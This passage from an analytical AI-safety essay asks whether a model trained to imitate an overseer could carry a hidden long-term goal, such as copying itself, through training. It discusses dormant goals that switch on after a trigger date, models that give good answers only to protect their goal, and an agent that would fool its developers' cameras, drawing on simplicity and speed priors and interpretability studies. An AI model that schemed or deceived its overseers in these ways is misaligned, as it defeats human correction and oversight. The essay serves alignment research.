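| Sokoban, layers reused | 1.29 million | 9 layers | 0.016% | 8 of 96 channels, mostly marking targets |
| Sokoban, no reuse | 3.07 million | 9 blocks of layers | 0.038% | Not measured |
| Leela's chess network | 109 million | 15 layers | 1.4% | Not measured |

These sizes include the parts of each network that read the board and choose the move. In the smallest network, a single layer that turns the finished plan into a move has about 0.8 million parameters. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a version with one recurrent layer instead of three. The difference in size implies that each recurrent layer has about 149,000 parameters, so the three planning layers together have about 450,000.

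Those 450,000 parameters are 18,000 times the 25 that could store a 50-bit pointer, so the pointer is the small part. But they are only 0.006 percent of our student. At 2 bits each, they could store about 19,000 of the invented biographies from Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. A planner as large as Leela's whole network would displace about 4.6 million biographies, and this larger loss would be more likely to hurt the performance of a student short of space.

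Our student might also need more parameters than the smallest Sokoban network to plan equally well, because it can't run the same layers again before producing a token. The Sokoban network that doesn't reuse layers had over twice as many parameters as the one that does, but solved 59 percent of medium-difficulty levels, compared with 77 percent. The smaller network also carries its plan over from one move to the next, so reuse may not explain the whole gap.

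No one seems to have measured how many parameters a planner that could move a factory would need. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, cite studies in which language models anticipated later words in tasks such as poetry and simple block stacking. This is some evidence that the models look ahead, but it doesn't show how large a general planner would be. Taufeeque and colleagues also consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents that appear to reason are optimizing a goal internally.

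### Which parts of a planner contain its goal?

Taufeeque and colleagues' 2025 study analyzed the Sokoban network they had trained the year before. Its memory consists of 96 *channels*, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. In 59 of them, a high value on a square means roughly "from here, go right" (or left, up or down), either for a box or for the player. Eight others mostly mark the targets, though some also mark boxes or the player. When the researchers erased what the 59 plan channels had carried over from earlier moves, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37, which include the target channels, lowered it by 10.5 percent. The network receives the board again before every move and can mark the targets afresh, so the smaller drop doesn't mean that the targets matter little.

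The network builds routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, one square at a time. Walls produce negative values that travel back along a route and erase it. When two routes compete, the one with the stronger values suppresses the other. The network represents the destination as a mark on certain squares, so moving the mark should redirect the planner.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) describes a similar intervention on a network trained to find cheese in a maze. Some of the network's channels track the cheese, and the researchers replaced their values with values from other mazes. This could change where the network went, but not always as intended. When the replacement values came from mazes with cheese in the bottom right, the network usually went to the top right, where the cheese had been during training. A tendency learned in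 training therefore seems to have affected its route too.

Training subtracted 0.1 points per move, so the Sokoban network should prefer short routes, and it usually does. But Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plan channels don't record a route's length. The network extends every route at the same speed, so it chooses short routes because they connect first. To test this, the researchers gave it two unfinished routes to the same target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing two squares. It chose the longer one. The apparent preference for short routes is a side effect of how the planner works, so nobody could change it by moving a mark without also changing the planner.

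The 2025 study calls this network a learned optimizer with a learned value function. In 2024, the team had tentatively concluded that the network did not choose between plans by comparing their values, because their probes couldn't find a value for each plan. The later study found that the choice depends largely on the strength of the activations that encode each route. A planner can evidently make choices without storing its goal in a form that researchers know how to look for.

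In this network, at least, the destination is much easier to separate from the planner than the way of getting there. Training probably caused this, since each level puts the targets somewhere new and a planner tied to one destination would fail. If the overseer answers many kinds of question, our student's training varies the aim in a similar way. Copying itself is also a destination, so the student's planner might accept it, but the student would still pursue it in whatever way its training had built in.

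### Attaching an idle reward to a fixed policy

One could try to avoid all this by defining the planner and the goal from behaviour alone. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann examine this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). Write a policy π as the result of giving a reward R to a planner p:

$$\pi = p(R)$$

The planner can be any rule for turning rewards into behaviour, including a bad one, because real agents make mistakes. The same behaviour can therefore be split into a planner and a reward in more than one way. A hiker who walks in circles may be trying to get home and failing, or may enjoy walking in circles.

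Our plain student's behaviour fits many pairs of planner and reward. The student could be a perfect planner whose reward is 1 for the answer it gives and 0 for any other. It could be a planner that always picks the worst option, with the opposite reward. Or it could be a planner that produces the same policy whatever its reward is.

It would be natural to choose the simplest pair, but the title of the paper gives its answer to that. Let K stand for the length of the shortest program that produces something. Any pair that generates the policy is itself a program for the policy, so no pair can be much shorter than K(π). But one can make a planner that ignores its reward by taking the shortest program for the policy and adding a fixed instruction to disregard R. Up to a constant c, then,

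$$K(\pi) - c \;\le\; K(p, R) \ \text{ for every pair with } p(R) = \pi, \qquad K(p_{\text{ignore}}, 0) \;\le\; K(\pi) + c$$

The pair with no real goal is about as short as any pair can be, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer a more sensible one.

This also shows that attaching a reward to a fixed policy means little. We could add "maximize the number of copies" to the planner that ignores rewards, using perhaps a few hundred bits. The student would then contain a description of the goal, but it would behave the same way after the trigger date as before it. A goal matters only if a different goal would have led to different behaviour in some circumstance. For the dormant student, that requires a planner that responds to the goal once the date arrives, and a link between the two. The bits that specify the goal are therefore a lower bound on the total the student needs, and they don't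 make it dangerous on their own.

The ambiguity is a problem for anyone who has only the student's outputs. Researchers with access to the parameters can sometimes do better, as they did with Sokoban, because the network contains only one of the mechanisms that would produce the same behaviour.

### The objection that planners have no neutral core

The pseudocode in the speed and simplicity post assumes a shared routine, a "value-neutral core" that will serve any objective. One commenter doubts that anyone knows how to get gradient descent to produce general thinking skills separately from goals. The commenter also objects that the routine is already an optimizer, so the code doesn't explain how a network would build one from simpler parts.

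The post's author replies that the code is only a simplification, and that the argument requires only that any optimizer have some minimum size. If the objective is a large collection of heuristics built into the planning, a second objective would take up more space, since it would need its own collection. A model that had always pursued one objective would also lack the heuristics to pursue another, which makes a smooth switch between them very unlikely.

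The objection weakens the case for a shared planner, but it also implies that an unrelated goal would be harder for the network to carry. If our student's skill at planning a factory move consists of thousands of habits about factories, the student can't simply apply them to copying software, and training doesn't build habits that it never uses. The Sokoban results support part of the objection, because the preference for short routes is inseparable from the planning. But they also show a planner that accepts a new destination on every level, so the objection looks too strong if it means that no part of a goal can be separated from the planning.

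It also does less to rule out goals that are close to the intended one. The commenter imagines an agent that is trained to guard diamonds and learns that its developers judge it through cameras. If it later gets the chance to fool the cameras, it will. The post's author accepts the example but calls it ordinary misalignment, because the agent isn't secretly pursuing something else while it guards the diamonds. But "keep the diamonds on camera" could still be an unexercised goal as we use the term here, if it never changes the agent's behaviour in training. That goal needs no second planner and hardly any new habits. Our student could likewise aim for a good recorded match with the overseer, and differ from the plain version only when it could alter the record. If planners and goals are hard to separate, the student is more likely to want something very close to what its training measured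 than to want copies of itself.

### Working for a distant end

Carlsmith suggests another cost in what he calls the "not your passion" argument. He imagines two people of equal ability who stack bricks in the desert for a million years. One loves stacking bricks, while the other wants to make paperclips and stacks bricks only because someone will pay him at the end. Carlsmith would bet on the first to be the better bricklayer. Someone who cares about the work builds up tastes and rules of thumb about bricks, and flexible reasoning about a distant payday may be a poor substitute.

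He puts little weight on this argument. People get tired, want other things and discount the distant future, all of which make a million-year plan harder for a human than it might be for a network. People who work purely for money also often do very well. He thinks the argument is stronger if a network's goals are a jumble of heuristics, because a network that devotes all its machinery to the task might then outperform one that devotes some of it to a distant aim.

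The argument applies to the consulted student but not to the dormant one, which answers training questions with the same habits as the plain version. But gradient descent trains the consulted student's habits too. If a feel for the overseer's style improves its answers, training will strengthen that feel whether the student cares about the overseer or about copies, just as a bricklayer who works for the money still gets better at handling bricks. After enough training, the two students could have the same tastes, and the consulted one would then be at a disadvantage only because it has to carry its goal and reason from that goal to the task.

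In the chess network, such tastes seem useful but imperfect. Its preference for safe moves grows in the later layers, where its playing strength also rises fastest. Sandmann and colleagues think the network learned this preference from ordinary positions, where it makes sense. In rare tactical positions, however, the preference makes the network reject a winning move it has already found. A student that relied more on planning might do better on questions like these and worse on the rest. Carlsmith's bet therefore seems safest for routine work, where a planner also helps the student least. On questions that take the overseer an hour, the difference in performance could be small enough that a training process with some slack would miss it.

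## Does a preference for simple programs count against an unused goal?

A student with room to spare can carry an extra goal without giving worse answers. Training might still be unlikely to produce that student if it prefers short programs to longer ones that give the same answers. A *simplicity prior* makes this preference exact by halving a program's weight for every extra bit of its description length L:

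$$P(\text{program}) \propto 2^{-L(\text{program})}$$

The halving comes from a model in which a computer reads its program from a series of coin flips. The flips have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing a particular 10-bit program, and each extra bit halves that chance. Training then rules out every program that gets a training answer wrong. The remaining programs keep their relative probabilities, so a program 20 bits longer than an equally accurate rival stays about a million times less probable, however many more training questions they both answer correctly.

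At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, those 20 bits would take up 10 of our student's 8 billion parameters. That is a negligible share of its capacity, but under a simplicity prior 20 bits are close to decisive. A lot therefore depends on whether training favors simplicity, and on exactly what kind.

### What "simple" means

Carlsmith thinks discussions of this topic are often vague about simplicity, and he separates several senses of it. *Re-writing simplicity* is the length of the program you would get by rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. The length depends on the language, but theorists often ignore this because any general-purpose language can imitate any other with a fixed prefix, so changing the language adds at most a constant. Carlsmith isn't sure that the constant can be ignored here. His doubt seems justified, since the goals in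 question may take only 50 bits, and a prefix that translates one language into another could easily take thousands.

*Parameter simplicity* is based on how many parameters the network uses for the algorithm. It is harder to define precisely, but training does have a limited number of parameters to work with. The two measures can differ. The dormant student's extra code might be one line of Python that makes it plan for copies after a certain date, but in the network that line could take the 8,192 parameters of a rank-1 adapter, or more.

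People also use "simple" to mean only "probable to begin with", which Carlsmith calls *trivial simplicity*. In a town where everyone is equally likely to be the murderer, "the murderer is a man" is simpler in this sense than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", because it takes less evidence to establish. Nobody can use this sense to argue that simple goals are likely, since it makes them likely by definition. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* makes a similar objection about description length. If we choose a language that gives short codes to likely hypotheses, "short" just means "likely".

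### Hubinger's argument from the simplest goal

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger compares models that all behave perfectly in training, but for different reasons. He assumes that training is demanding enough to require a model to fully understand what the developers want. For this part of the talk, he also assumes that similar training runs produce much the same model, whatever happens along the way.

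Hubinger's toy model divides each candidate into a world model, an optimization procedure and a goal. All the candidates share the first two parts, because they have to understand the same world and accomplish the same tasks. Any difference in length must therefore come from the goal, so Hubinger estimates the weight of each kind of model from the length of the shortest goal it could have.

A model with the developers' objective written into it has to store the objective's full description. A model could instead store a pointer to the objective, which is shorter. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a very short pointer to its mother, but the pointer fails if a human raises the duckling. A pointer that is right in every training case takes more bits. A third kind of model has an unrelated long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, and infers that it should meet the developers'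 objective for now. Any long-term goal will do for this, so the model can have the shortest one possible. When developers train for something more complicated, a goal that has to match their objective gets longer, while the gold-coin goal stays the same length. Hubinger concludes that the third kind of model should eventually be the simplest of the three.

The argument works for the gold-coin model because its consulted goal replaces a longer one. For our student the saving looks small, because the plain version already has a detailed model of the overseer and only needs an instruction to give the overseer's answer. That instruction might still have to distinguish what the overseer would say from what the training file records, which differ whenever someone makes a typing error. Picking the right one from 1,000 such candidates would take about 10 bits, which the consulted version could save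 by working out which candidate training rewards.

Hubinger doesn't know how large the gap is in general. He says developers might close a 10-bit gap with a modest measure such as combining several models, but a 10,000-bit gap could force them to rethink how they train.

A dormant goal adds its full length to the program because it doesn't replace any other part. Deleting the goal, its condition and its link to the planner leaves a shorter program that gives the same answers in training, so a student with a dormant goal can never be the shortest program that fits the data.

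### Paying for a place, but not for what fills it

A program with a dormant goal is longer than the shortest program, but we can't judge from that alone how probable dormant goals are, because there are so many of them. The student in our example wants copies of itself, but developers would be just as worried about one that wanted to hoard money or gold, so they need to know the combined probability of all these students.

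Suppose that the plain student's program is B bits long. Adding a place for a goal takes s bits, which cover the condition, the link to the planner and an instruction to pursue whatever the place contains. Filling the place takes another k bits. A student with one particular goal then has a weight of 2^−(B+s+k). If every setting of the k bits gives some goal, there are 2^k such students, and their combined weight is

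$$2^{k} \times 2^{-(B+s+k)} = 2^{-(B+s)}$$

If specifying a goal takes k = 50 bits, a student with one particular dormant goal is about a million billion times less probable, but there are also about a million billion possible goals, so the two factors cancel. The combined probability of students with dormant goals is therefore reduced by the extra code needed to hold a goal, but not by the bits that specify which goal it is.

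A comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* puts the same idea in words. "The goal is" is a shorter string than "the goal is helpfulness". If a program stops after "is" and the computer keeps reading, whatever random bits come next in its memory become the goal.

A consulted goal can vary in the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that the plain student needs 10 bits to pick out the overseer's answer. The dormant student needs those 10 bits plus another 30 for a place to hold its goal. The consulted student doesn't need the 10 bits, and it needs only 5 for a place to hold its goal because it already has a planner that accepts goals.

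| Version | Bits that must be right | Bits free to vary | Weight of one particular program, relative to plain | Combined weight, relative to plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dormant | 40 | 50 | 2^−80 | 2^−30, or about one in a billion |
| Consulted | 5 | 50 | 2^−45, or about one in 35 trillion | 2^5, or 32 times the weight |

Each consulted student is about 35 trillion times less probable than the plain one, but together they are 32 times more probable. If their place took 15 bits instead of 5, together they would be 32 times less probable. Nobody can currently estimate these lengths to within 10 bits, so we don't know the direction of the effect for consulted goals. We do know it for dormant goals, because s can't be negative.

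Some of what a dormant goal needs can vary as freely as its content. The trigger can be any date that training never reaches. If training uses up the first ten years of a century, nine tenths of the possible dates will work. Restricting the trigger to those dates takes about 0.15 bits, compared with 16 bits to specify one particular day. But many settings of the 50 bits may produce nonsense. If only one in 1,000 gives a goal that anyone should worry about, the students with worrying goals need 10 bits more.

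The link to the planner probably lowers the combined weight the most, since only certain settings will let a plan override the student's habits. If 1,000 bits have to take particular values, the combined weight falls to 2^−1000 of the plain student's, and the freedom to choose a goal can't make up for that.

### Imitating for one's own ends

A questioner at Hubinger's talk suggested that a model with its own agenda must be more complex, because it has its own goal and also has to model the training process. Hubinger replied that it needs more computation but not a longer program, because what it infers about the developers' objective exists only in its activations, the temporary values it computes for each input, so the program doesn't have to contain it.

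An honest model could also store only a pointer to "whatever training rewards" and work out the details itself. Hubinger thinks this pointer is harder to get right than it sounds, since the reward could mean a mathematical function or the values in certain transistors. A model whose goal is gold coins, and which must survive training to get them, has a reason to work out the correct meaning, so training doesn't have to build that meaning into its goal.

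Carlsmith suspects that this reasoning adds something to the program. A schemer has to work out why good answers help it and when to stop giving them, which he suggests could take extra parameters. Our student's general planner would do some of this work. But the student saved only about 10 bits, the storage of 5 parameters, so even a small piece of extra machinery would more than cancel the saving.

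Carlsmith estimates that a less simple goal takes at most 50 extra parameters, so he expects very small differences overall. In the explanation he finds most compelling, simplicity matters because it frees parameters, and freeing 50 would hardly improve a model's answers. Under the simplicity prior, however, 50 bits change the odds by a factor of a million billion. Someone who thinks training follows this prior can accept Carlsmith's arithmetic and still expect simplicity to decide which goal a model gets.

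### Maximizing hydrogen

If training selects very hard for simple goals, and the route it takes doesn't affect the result, it should arrive at the simplest long-term goal available. Carlsmith uses "maximize hydrogen" as a stand-in for that goal. A model trained only to collect gold coins might then end up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen, even if hydrogen never came up in training. He is sceptical of this prediction. Common stories about scheming involve goals with some connection to training, such as getting gold things for all time.

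The simplicity prior doesn't quite predict hydrogen. Suppose that a pointer to hydrogen takes 20 bits and most other goals take 50. Hydrogen is then a billion times more probable than any one of the 50-bit goals, but it has only about a millionth of the total weight. The longer goals can share nearly all the rest, so the network would probably end up with a goal that nobody could have guessed. Hydrogen would be the likely goal only if the preference for simplicity were steeper. If each extra bit divided a program's weight by four instead of two, the greater number of long programs would no longer make up for their lower weight, and hydrogen would be about 1,000 times more probable than all the 50-bit goals together.

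This answers only part of the objection, because an unguessable goal is no more connected to gold coins than hydrogen is. Concepts that matter in training are arguably easier to point to, but as Carlsmith notes, that also helps the intended goal, which is especially salient in training.

He also gives a reason to doubt that a preference for simplicity would apply to goals at all. Networks may favour simple functions because real-world patterns tend to be simple, so the preference helps them predict. But there is no true goal for a network to discover, so a simpler goal isn't more accurate than a complicated one.

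Strong selection for simplicity would also weaken the consulted student's reason to imitate. It gives good answers to preserve its goal, but if it knows that training will keep simplifying its goal anyway, it can't expect imitation to protect the goal. In discussion with Carlsmith, Hubinger replied that the model could still reason that it might be the one training favours, and should behave well in case it is. Carlsmith questions why a model would believe this if it could tell that its goal wasn't yet as simple as possible. A dormant goal doesn't lead the model to imitate in this way, and training could simplify that goal most by removing it.

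### What the counting argument counts

Hubinger also argues by counting models. He says there is essentially one way for a model to have exactly the developers' values built in, but a model that only needs to survive training can have any goal, so there are far more models of the second kind. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of this argument. If we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, and have no strong reason to expect a Y, we are much more likely to get an X.

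*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* parodies the counting argument. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and more than 10^430,000,000 ways to assign answers to them that match the examples. Almost all of these give wrong answers to most other pairs, so a count predicts that the network will fail on new sums, but it generalizes. Networks can also represent functions that match the examples but fail on other inputs. When other researchers rewarded networks for failing on data outside the training set, the networks reached near-perfect accuracy in training and did no better than chance on new data.

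The essay argues that counting possibilities assumes they are all equally likely, which is rarely justified. Dividing the same possibilities differently gives a different answer. For example, dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" gives any event a probability of 50 percent. The essay concludes that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

In the comments on the essay, Hubinger and others defend a corrected version that takes account of how many programs compute each function. Many programs compute a simple function, because it needs only a few bits and the others can take any value. In the addition example, a program that looks up every sum in a table can hold anything in the entries for unseen pairs, so only its 992 training entries have to be right. At about 14 bits each, those entries need roughly 14,000 bits, while a program that actually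 adds might need a few hundred. The simplicity prior therefore predicts that the network will learn to add, as it does.

A consulted goal doesn't require those 14,000 bits, because the student, whatever its goal, gets the training answers right by working out what the overseer would say. The parody refutes an argument based on counting functions, but it doesn't apply to goals that all lead a capable model to the same answers.

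A dormant goal is more like a program that adds correctly except on certain pairs. Suppose that the exceptions are a fraction q of all pairs, chosen at random. The chance that none of them appears among n training examples is (1 − q)^n, so avoiding the training examples costs

$$-n \log_2 (1-q) \ \text{bits}$$

With 992 examples, a program that is wrong about half of all pairs needs 992 bits to get every example right. One that is wrong about one pair in 1,000 needs only 1.4, on top of the bits it needs to have exceptions at all. Good results on new sums are therefore strong evidence against frequent exceptions but weak evidence against rare ones. The evidence is even weaker if the exceptions depend on a date, because developers can't sample test questions from a period that hasn't started.

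Another reviewer of the essay points to an experiment in which training did better than a pessimistic count of possible goals would suggest. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on video game levels where a coin was always at the right-hand edge, and the agent learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training levels fixed this, though countless stranger goals would have fitted the new levels equally well. A commenter replies that this agent is far from being able to scheme. It can't reason that playing well would serve some unrelated goal, so an unrelated goal wouldn't lead it to collect the coin. Hubinger's argument applies only to a model that understands its training well enough to reason this way.

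### How training weights the possibilities

Theory gives some reason to think that networks start out with a preference for simple functions. According to the Levin bound, as Carlsmith describes it, the probability that randomly chosen parameters implement a function f has an upper limit:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-K(f) + O(1)}$$

K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f, and O(1) is a constant that doesn't depend on f. Carlsmith suspects that the result is close to empty, because it seems to hold for any way of choosing the parameters. He is more interested in experiments with small networks, where random parameters did tend to produce functions that compress well. The bound also shows only that complicated functions must be improbable. It doesn't establish that a student with 30 extra bits is a billion times less probable than one without them, because the constant could be larger than 30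 bits.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* argues that the known biases of networks are evidence against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle cue. This is a problem for the dormant student, whose behaviour depends entirely on a date. If training resists such sharp changes, short code for the trigger would not help. But the student also has to answer ordinary questions correctly when one word reverses the answer, so the bias can't be strong enough to prevent every abrupt change.

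The more recent *behavioral selection model* focuses on which patterns of thought lead an AI to act in ways that make training keep those patterns. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three kinds of AI with such patterns. Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something close to it, such as reward. Schemers want to be selected because that serves a long-term goal, which could be almost anything. Kludges pursue a collection of proxies that happen to work in training, such as flattering the user. At their best, all three behave the same way in training, so selection on behaviour doesn't favour any one of them.

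We could use a simplicity prior to choose between a schemer, a fitness-seeker and a kludge. Almost any goal will do for a schemer, so its goal takes few bits to specify. A fitness-seeker's goal has to point to one particular thing, and a kludge has to include a whole list of proxies that fit the training data. If the rest of the program were the same length, the kludge would be the least probable. But a prior over finished programs leaves out how easy each one is to build, and a kludge may be the easiest for gradient descent because each proxy can improve the score separately.

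The dormant student's goal doesn't fit any of these patterns well. It causes no actions in training, so training doesn't select for it, and it could reach deployment only alongside patterns that training keeps for other reasons. The follow-up also predicts that AI motivations will change during deployment, especially once AIs have better memory and can communicate better with copies of themselves. A student that acquired a goal this way would not have carried it through training, so a preference for short programs during training could not have removed it.

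## Does a limit on computation count against an unused goal?

The consulted student might have a slightly shorter program than the plain student, but it needs more computation to answer. On every question it has to reason from "I want more copies of myself" to "I should give the overseer's answer", while the plain student starts on the answer straight away. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger describes speed as the one respect in which models with a hidden agenda are clearly at a disadvantage.

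A simplicity prior counts only what a model stores in its parameters, so it leaves out this computation, which happens in the activations on each run. The plain student stores the instruction to give the overseer's answer, while the consulted student works out that instruction on every run.

### Three ways to measure computation

Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, objected that the standard simplicity prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, and proposed an alternative that takes computing time into account. Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, describe a speed prior as a probability distribution that puts low probability on strings no program can compute efficiently. Their version takes doubly exponential time to compute, so it is a theoretical standard that a developer could not train with.

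A simple prior of this kind divides a program's weight by its running time T:

$$P(\text{program}) \propto \frac{2^{-L}}{T} = 2^{-(L + \log_2 T)}$$

Doubling the running time then counts against a student as much as one extra bit of length. If the plain student needs 320 steps for an answer and the consulted student needs 330, the penalty for the extra steps is log₂(330/320), or about 0.04 bits. A speed prior in this strict sense would therefore barely penalize a goal that took ten steps to consult. Even taking a million years to answer instead of a second would add a penalty of only about 45 bits.

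AI safety researchers use the term "speed prior" more loosely. In a 2022 post, *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger applies it to a class of preferences, some based on running time and others on the size or depth of a circuit. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* lists penalties that developers could add to training for a network's size, depth or average computation per task.

A *circuit* here is a network of logic gates with no loops, where each gate combines a few bits into one. Running time is the total work done on one input, circuit size is the number of gates, and circuit depth is how long the circuit takes to produce its output when gates run in parallel. An unused goal adds quite different amounts to these three measures.

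| Measure | What it counts | Consulted goal | Dormant goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | Steps carried out for one input | The steps from goal to imitation, on every input | Only the check of the condition |
| Circuit size | Every gate, whether or not it affects the answer | Gates for the goal and the reasoning, less whatever they replace | Gates for the goal, the condition and the link to the planner |
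| Circuit depth | The longest chain of gates | Extra depth only if the answer has to wait for the reasoning | None if the check runs alongside other work |

Circuit size is partly a measure of simplicity because, as Hubinger points out, the number of gates is a kind of description length. The smallest circuit that gives the training answers can't contain a dormant goal, for the same reason that the shortest program can't. A consulted goal is harder to rule out because the circuit uses it to produce those answers.

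### "Should I predict well?"

Paul Christiano raised this harder case in a 2018 post, *Open question*. He asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a *daemon*, meaning an agent that predicts well for its own reasons and might stop doing so when conditions change. One of his examples is the smallest circuit that predicts his own behaviour to a given accuracy, which is close to how our student predicts its overseer's behaviour.

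Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit that predicts well would not contain a daemon. If a daemon goes through some complicated reasoning to decide whether to predict well, a smaller circuit could leave out that reasoning and "skip straight to the answer". This would also remove the danger, because a circuit that doesn't make that decision can't decide against predicting well. He also reasons that the daemon must do the work of prediction somewhere, so the part that does it is a smaller circuit inside the larger one.

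If a group of gates in the consulted student outputs "yes, match the overseer" on every input, you can remove the group and connect a permanent "yes" to whatever comes next. This shortcut works only for conclusions that never vary. The student may also use its goal to work out what counts as a match on a particular question, such as whether to reproduce an obvious typing error. A smaller circuit would need another way to settle that, such as the ten or so stored bits we gave the plain student earlier.

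Christiano names two obstacles to a proof. Nobody has precise definitions of terms like "daemon", and the parts of a computation can be tangled together. In the extreme case, the daemon is cryptographically obfuscated, meaning scrambled so that nobody can feasibly tell which gates do what. No efficient procedure could then turn the daemon's circuit into a smaller one that still solves the problem. A smaller circuit might still exist, but the most natural way to prove that, by showing how to build it from the larger one, would not work.

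Gradient descent is an efficient procedure, so it would face the same obstacle and could stay with a consulted student even if a smaller plain one existed. There is no evident reason for gradient descent to scramble a network the way a cryptographer would, but a milder tangle might be enough to stop small parameter changes from leading to the smaller student.

Christiano didn't think the question mattered much in itself, because almost all realistic learning procedures also strongly favor simplicity. He hoped an easy version of the problem would help with harder ones.

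### An opponent inside the circuit

In the comments, one reader proposed a counterexample in which we train a circuit to predict an opponent's moves in a series of games. Even the smallest accurate circuit has to contain an adversary, because the opponent is one. To answer the objection that we got an adversary because we asked for one, the commenter supposes the opponent knows that later games will differ from the training games. During training, the opponent plays like another agent that looks for a strategy whose best reply has the strongest possible counter-reply. We learn the best reply and win, then lose once the games change.

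The smallest circuit is dangerous here, but it doesn't contain an unused goal. The opponent's scheme determines its moves in training, so a circuit without the scheme would mispredict them. The equivalent for our student would be a human overseer who slanted the answers as part of a long-term plan. The student could learn the plan by imitating the overseer well, and no preference for small or fast programs would remove it.

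### A fast search can find a slow program

Hubinger's 2019 post *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* gave a more general argument. Some tasks, such as "classify this image according to these examples", require learning on the spot. The fastest way to handle many tasks of this kind may be to search for a program that fits the examples and then run it. A fast search returns a program it can reach quickly, which is likely to be a simple one rather than the fastest one, and simple programs might be the ones with goals of their own.

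The formal version takes a set of tasks 𝒯, each with its own situations, actions and rewards. Let V_T(π) be the expected reward of a policy π on task T, and let π_learn be the smallest circuit whose average reward over the set is at least B. Hubinger assumes that π_learn works by searching for a policy and running it, and that on at least one task, T_bad, the policy it finds is deceptive.

He then builds a single task, T*, that picks one of the original tasks at random and plays it through without ever crossing into another. A policy's expected reward on T* is its average reward over the set:

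$$V_{T^*}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{T \in \mathcal{T}}\big[V_T(\pi)\big]$$

So the smallest circuit that reaches B on T* is still π_learn. Since T* sometimes presents T_bad, this circuit sometimes behaves deceptively. Hubinger grants that it is, in a sense, trying to do the right thing, because it looks for a policy that solves the problem, but nothing makes it favor a small one.

A commenter noticed that the proof uses no property of deception, so you could replace "deceptive" with any other description of behaviour. The proof also doesn't use the assumption that the circuit searches. It only turns a statement about a set of tasks into a statement about one task, so the argument depends on whether the two assumptions are plausible. Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general, and said the story about search was meant to make the assumptions believable.

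Another commenter doubted the first assumption. The commenter argued that people use machine learning because they can't write a direct program for recognizing images, but that such a program might be faster. Selecting for the fastest program should therefore remove an unnecessary search just as it removes unnecessary scheming. Hubinger replied that storing every solution in advance takes more resources as problems are added, while a learning algorithm needs about the same amount for each one. He would be surprised if anything beat a procedure like gradient descent at finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. The commenter accepted that a table of solutions would fail, but still expected a collection of good heuristics to be fastest.

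Our student probably needs to learn some things on the spot, since people can ask the overseer to apply a rule they have just invented. The second assumption is harder to accept for a network this shallow. The student would have only 320 steps to search for a program and run it, and a program that plans for the distant future needs steps for that planning. Any goal that arose this way would exist only in the activations for one question. The student would not have carried it through training, so there could have been no penalty for storing it. Hubinger's argument is therefore a reason to distrust speed as a guarantee of safety, but it doesn't show that an unused goal takes fewer resources to carry.

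His view of circuit priors has changed more than once. In *Musings on the Speed Prior* he was sceptical of speed priors in general but left open the possibility that circuit size was the right measure, partly because it doesn't require choosing how to trade speed against simplicity. In a later exchange about counting arguments, he wrote that he had once thought a circuit prior might rule out deceptive alignment but no longer did. He now expects more from experiments than from theory.

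### Three programs and an exchange rate

The trade between speed and simplicity is the subject of *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*. The post compares the three programs described earlier, an honest one and two deceptive ones, which correspond to our plain, consulted and dormant students. Write c(x) for the description length of a component and t(x) for the time it takes. All three programs share their knowledge, their planner and the planning for the current task, which leaves these differences:

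| Program | Length beyond the shared parts | Time beyond the shared parts |
|---|---|---|
| Honest (plain) | c(training aim) | t(training aim) |
| Simple deceptive (consulted) | c(own goal) + c(combine) | t(combine) + t(find training aim) + t(plan for outside world) |
| Fast deceptive (dormant) | c(training aim) + c(own goal) + c(check) | t(training aim) + t(check) |

The "combine" step joins the training task and the outside world into one planning problem, and "check" tests whether training has ended.

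The dormant program is longer than the honest one and also slower, if only just, so it loses whichever way a prior trades length against time. The consulted program is slower too, but it is shorter if its own goal and the combining step take fewer bits than the training aim. Which of the two a prior favours then depends on an exchange rate, g, that converts bits of description into the amount of time they are worth. Leaving out the smaller terms, the consulted program can win only if

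$$t(\text{find training aim}) < g\big(c(\text{training aim})\big)$$

In words, working out the aim afresh each time has to be cheaper than storing it.

The post tentatively suggests that storing a fact usually takes fewer resources than searching for it, because searching also means considering several wrong candidates. Chess programs give some support. People improved these programs so much by working on their rules of thumb for a few years that matching the gain without that work would take exponentially more computing power. The post calls the intuition vague and asks for better estimates.

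In the illustration from the last section, students with consulted goals together had 32 times the plain student's weight, an advantage of 5 bits. To reverse that, the penalty for ten extra steps would have to exceed 5 bits. Under the prior that divides by running time, the penalty is 0.04 bits, so it would have to be over 100 times larger.

Raising the penalty on time that far has side effects. *Musings on the Speed Prior* and *Training trace priors and speed priors* both describe how a strong enough penalty favours a lookup table that memorizes every training answer. Such a table has no hidden goals, but it can't answer new questions. Hubinger also imagines a program that learns to simulate balls bouncing around in a box. If the balls only hit their near neighbours during training, a speed prior favours checking only for nearby collisions, and the simulation fails once the balls mix. A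 preference for speed removes both an unused goal and the ability to handle distant collisions because training needed neither.

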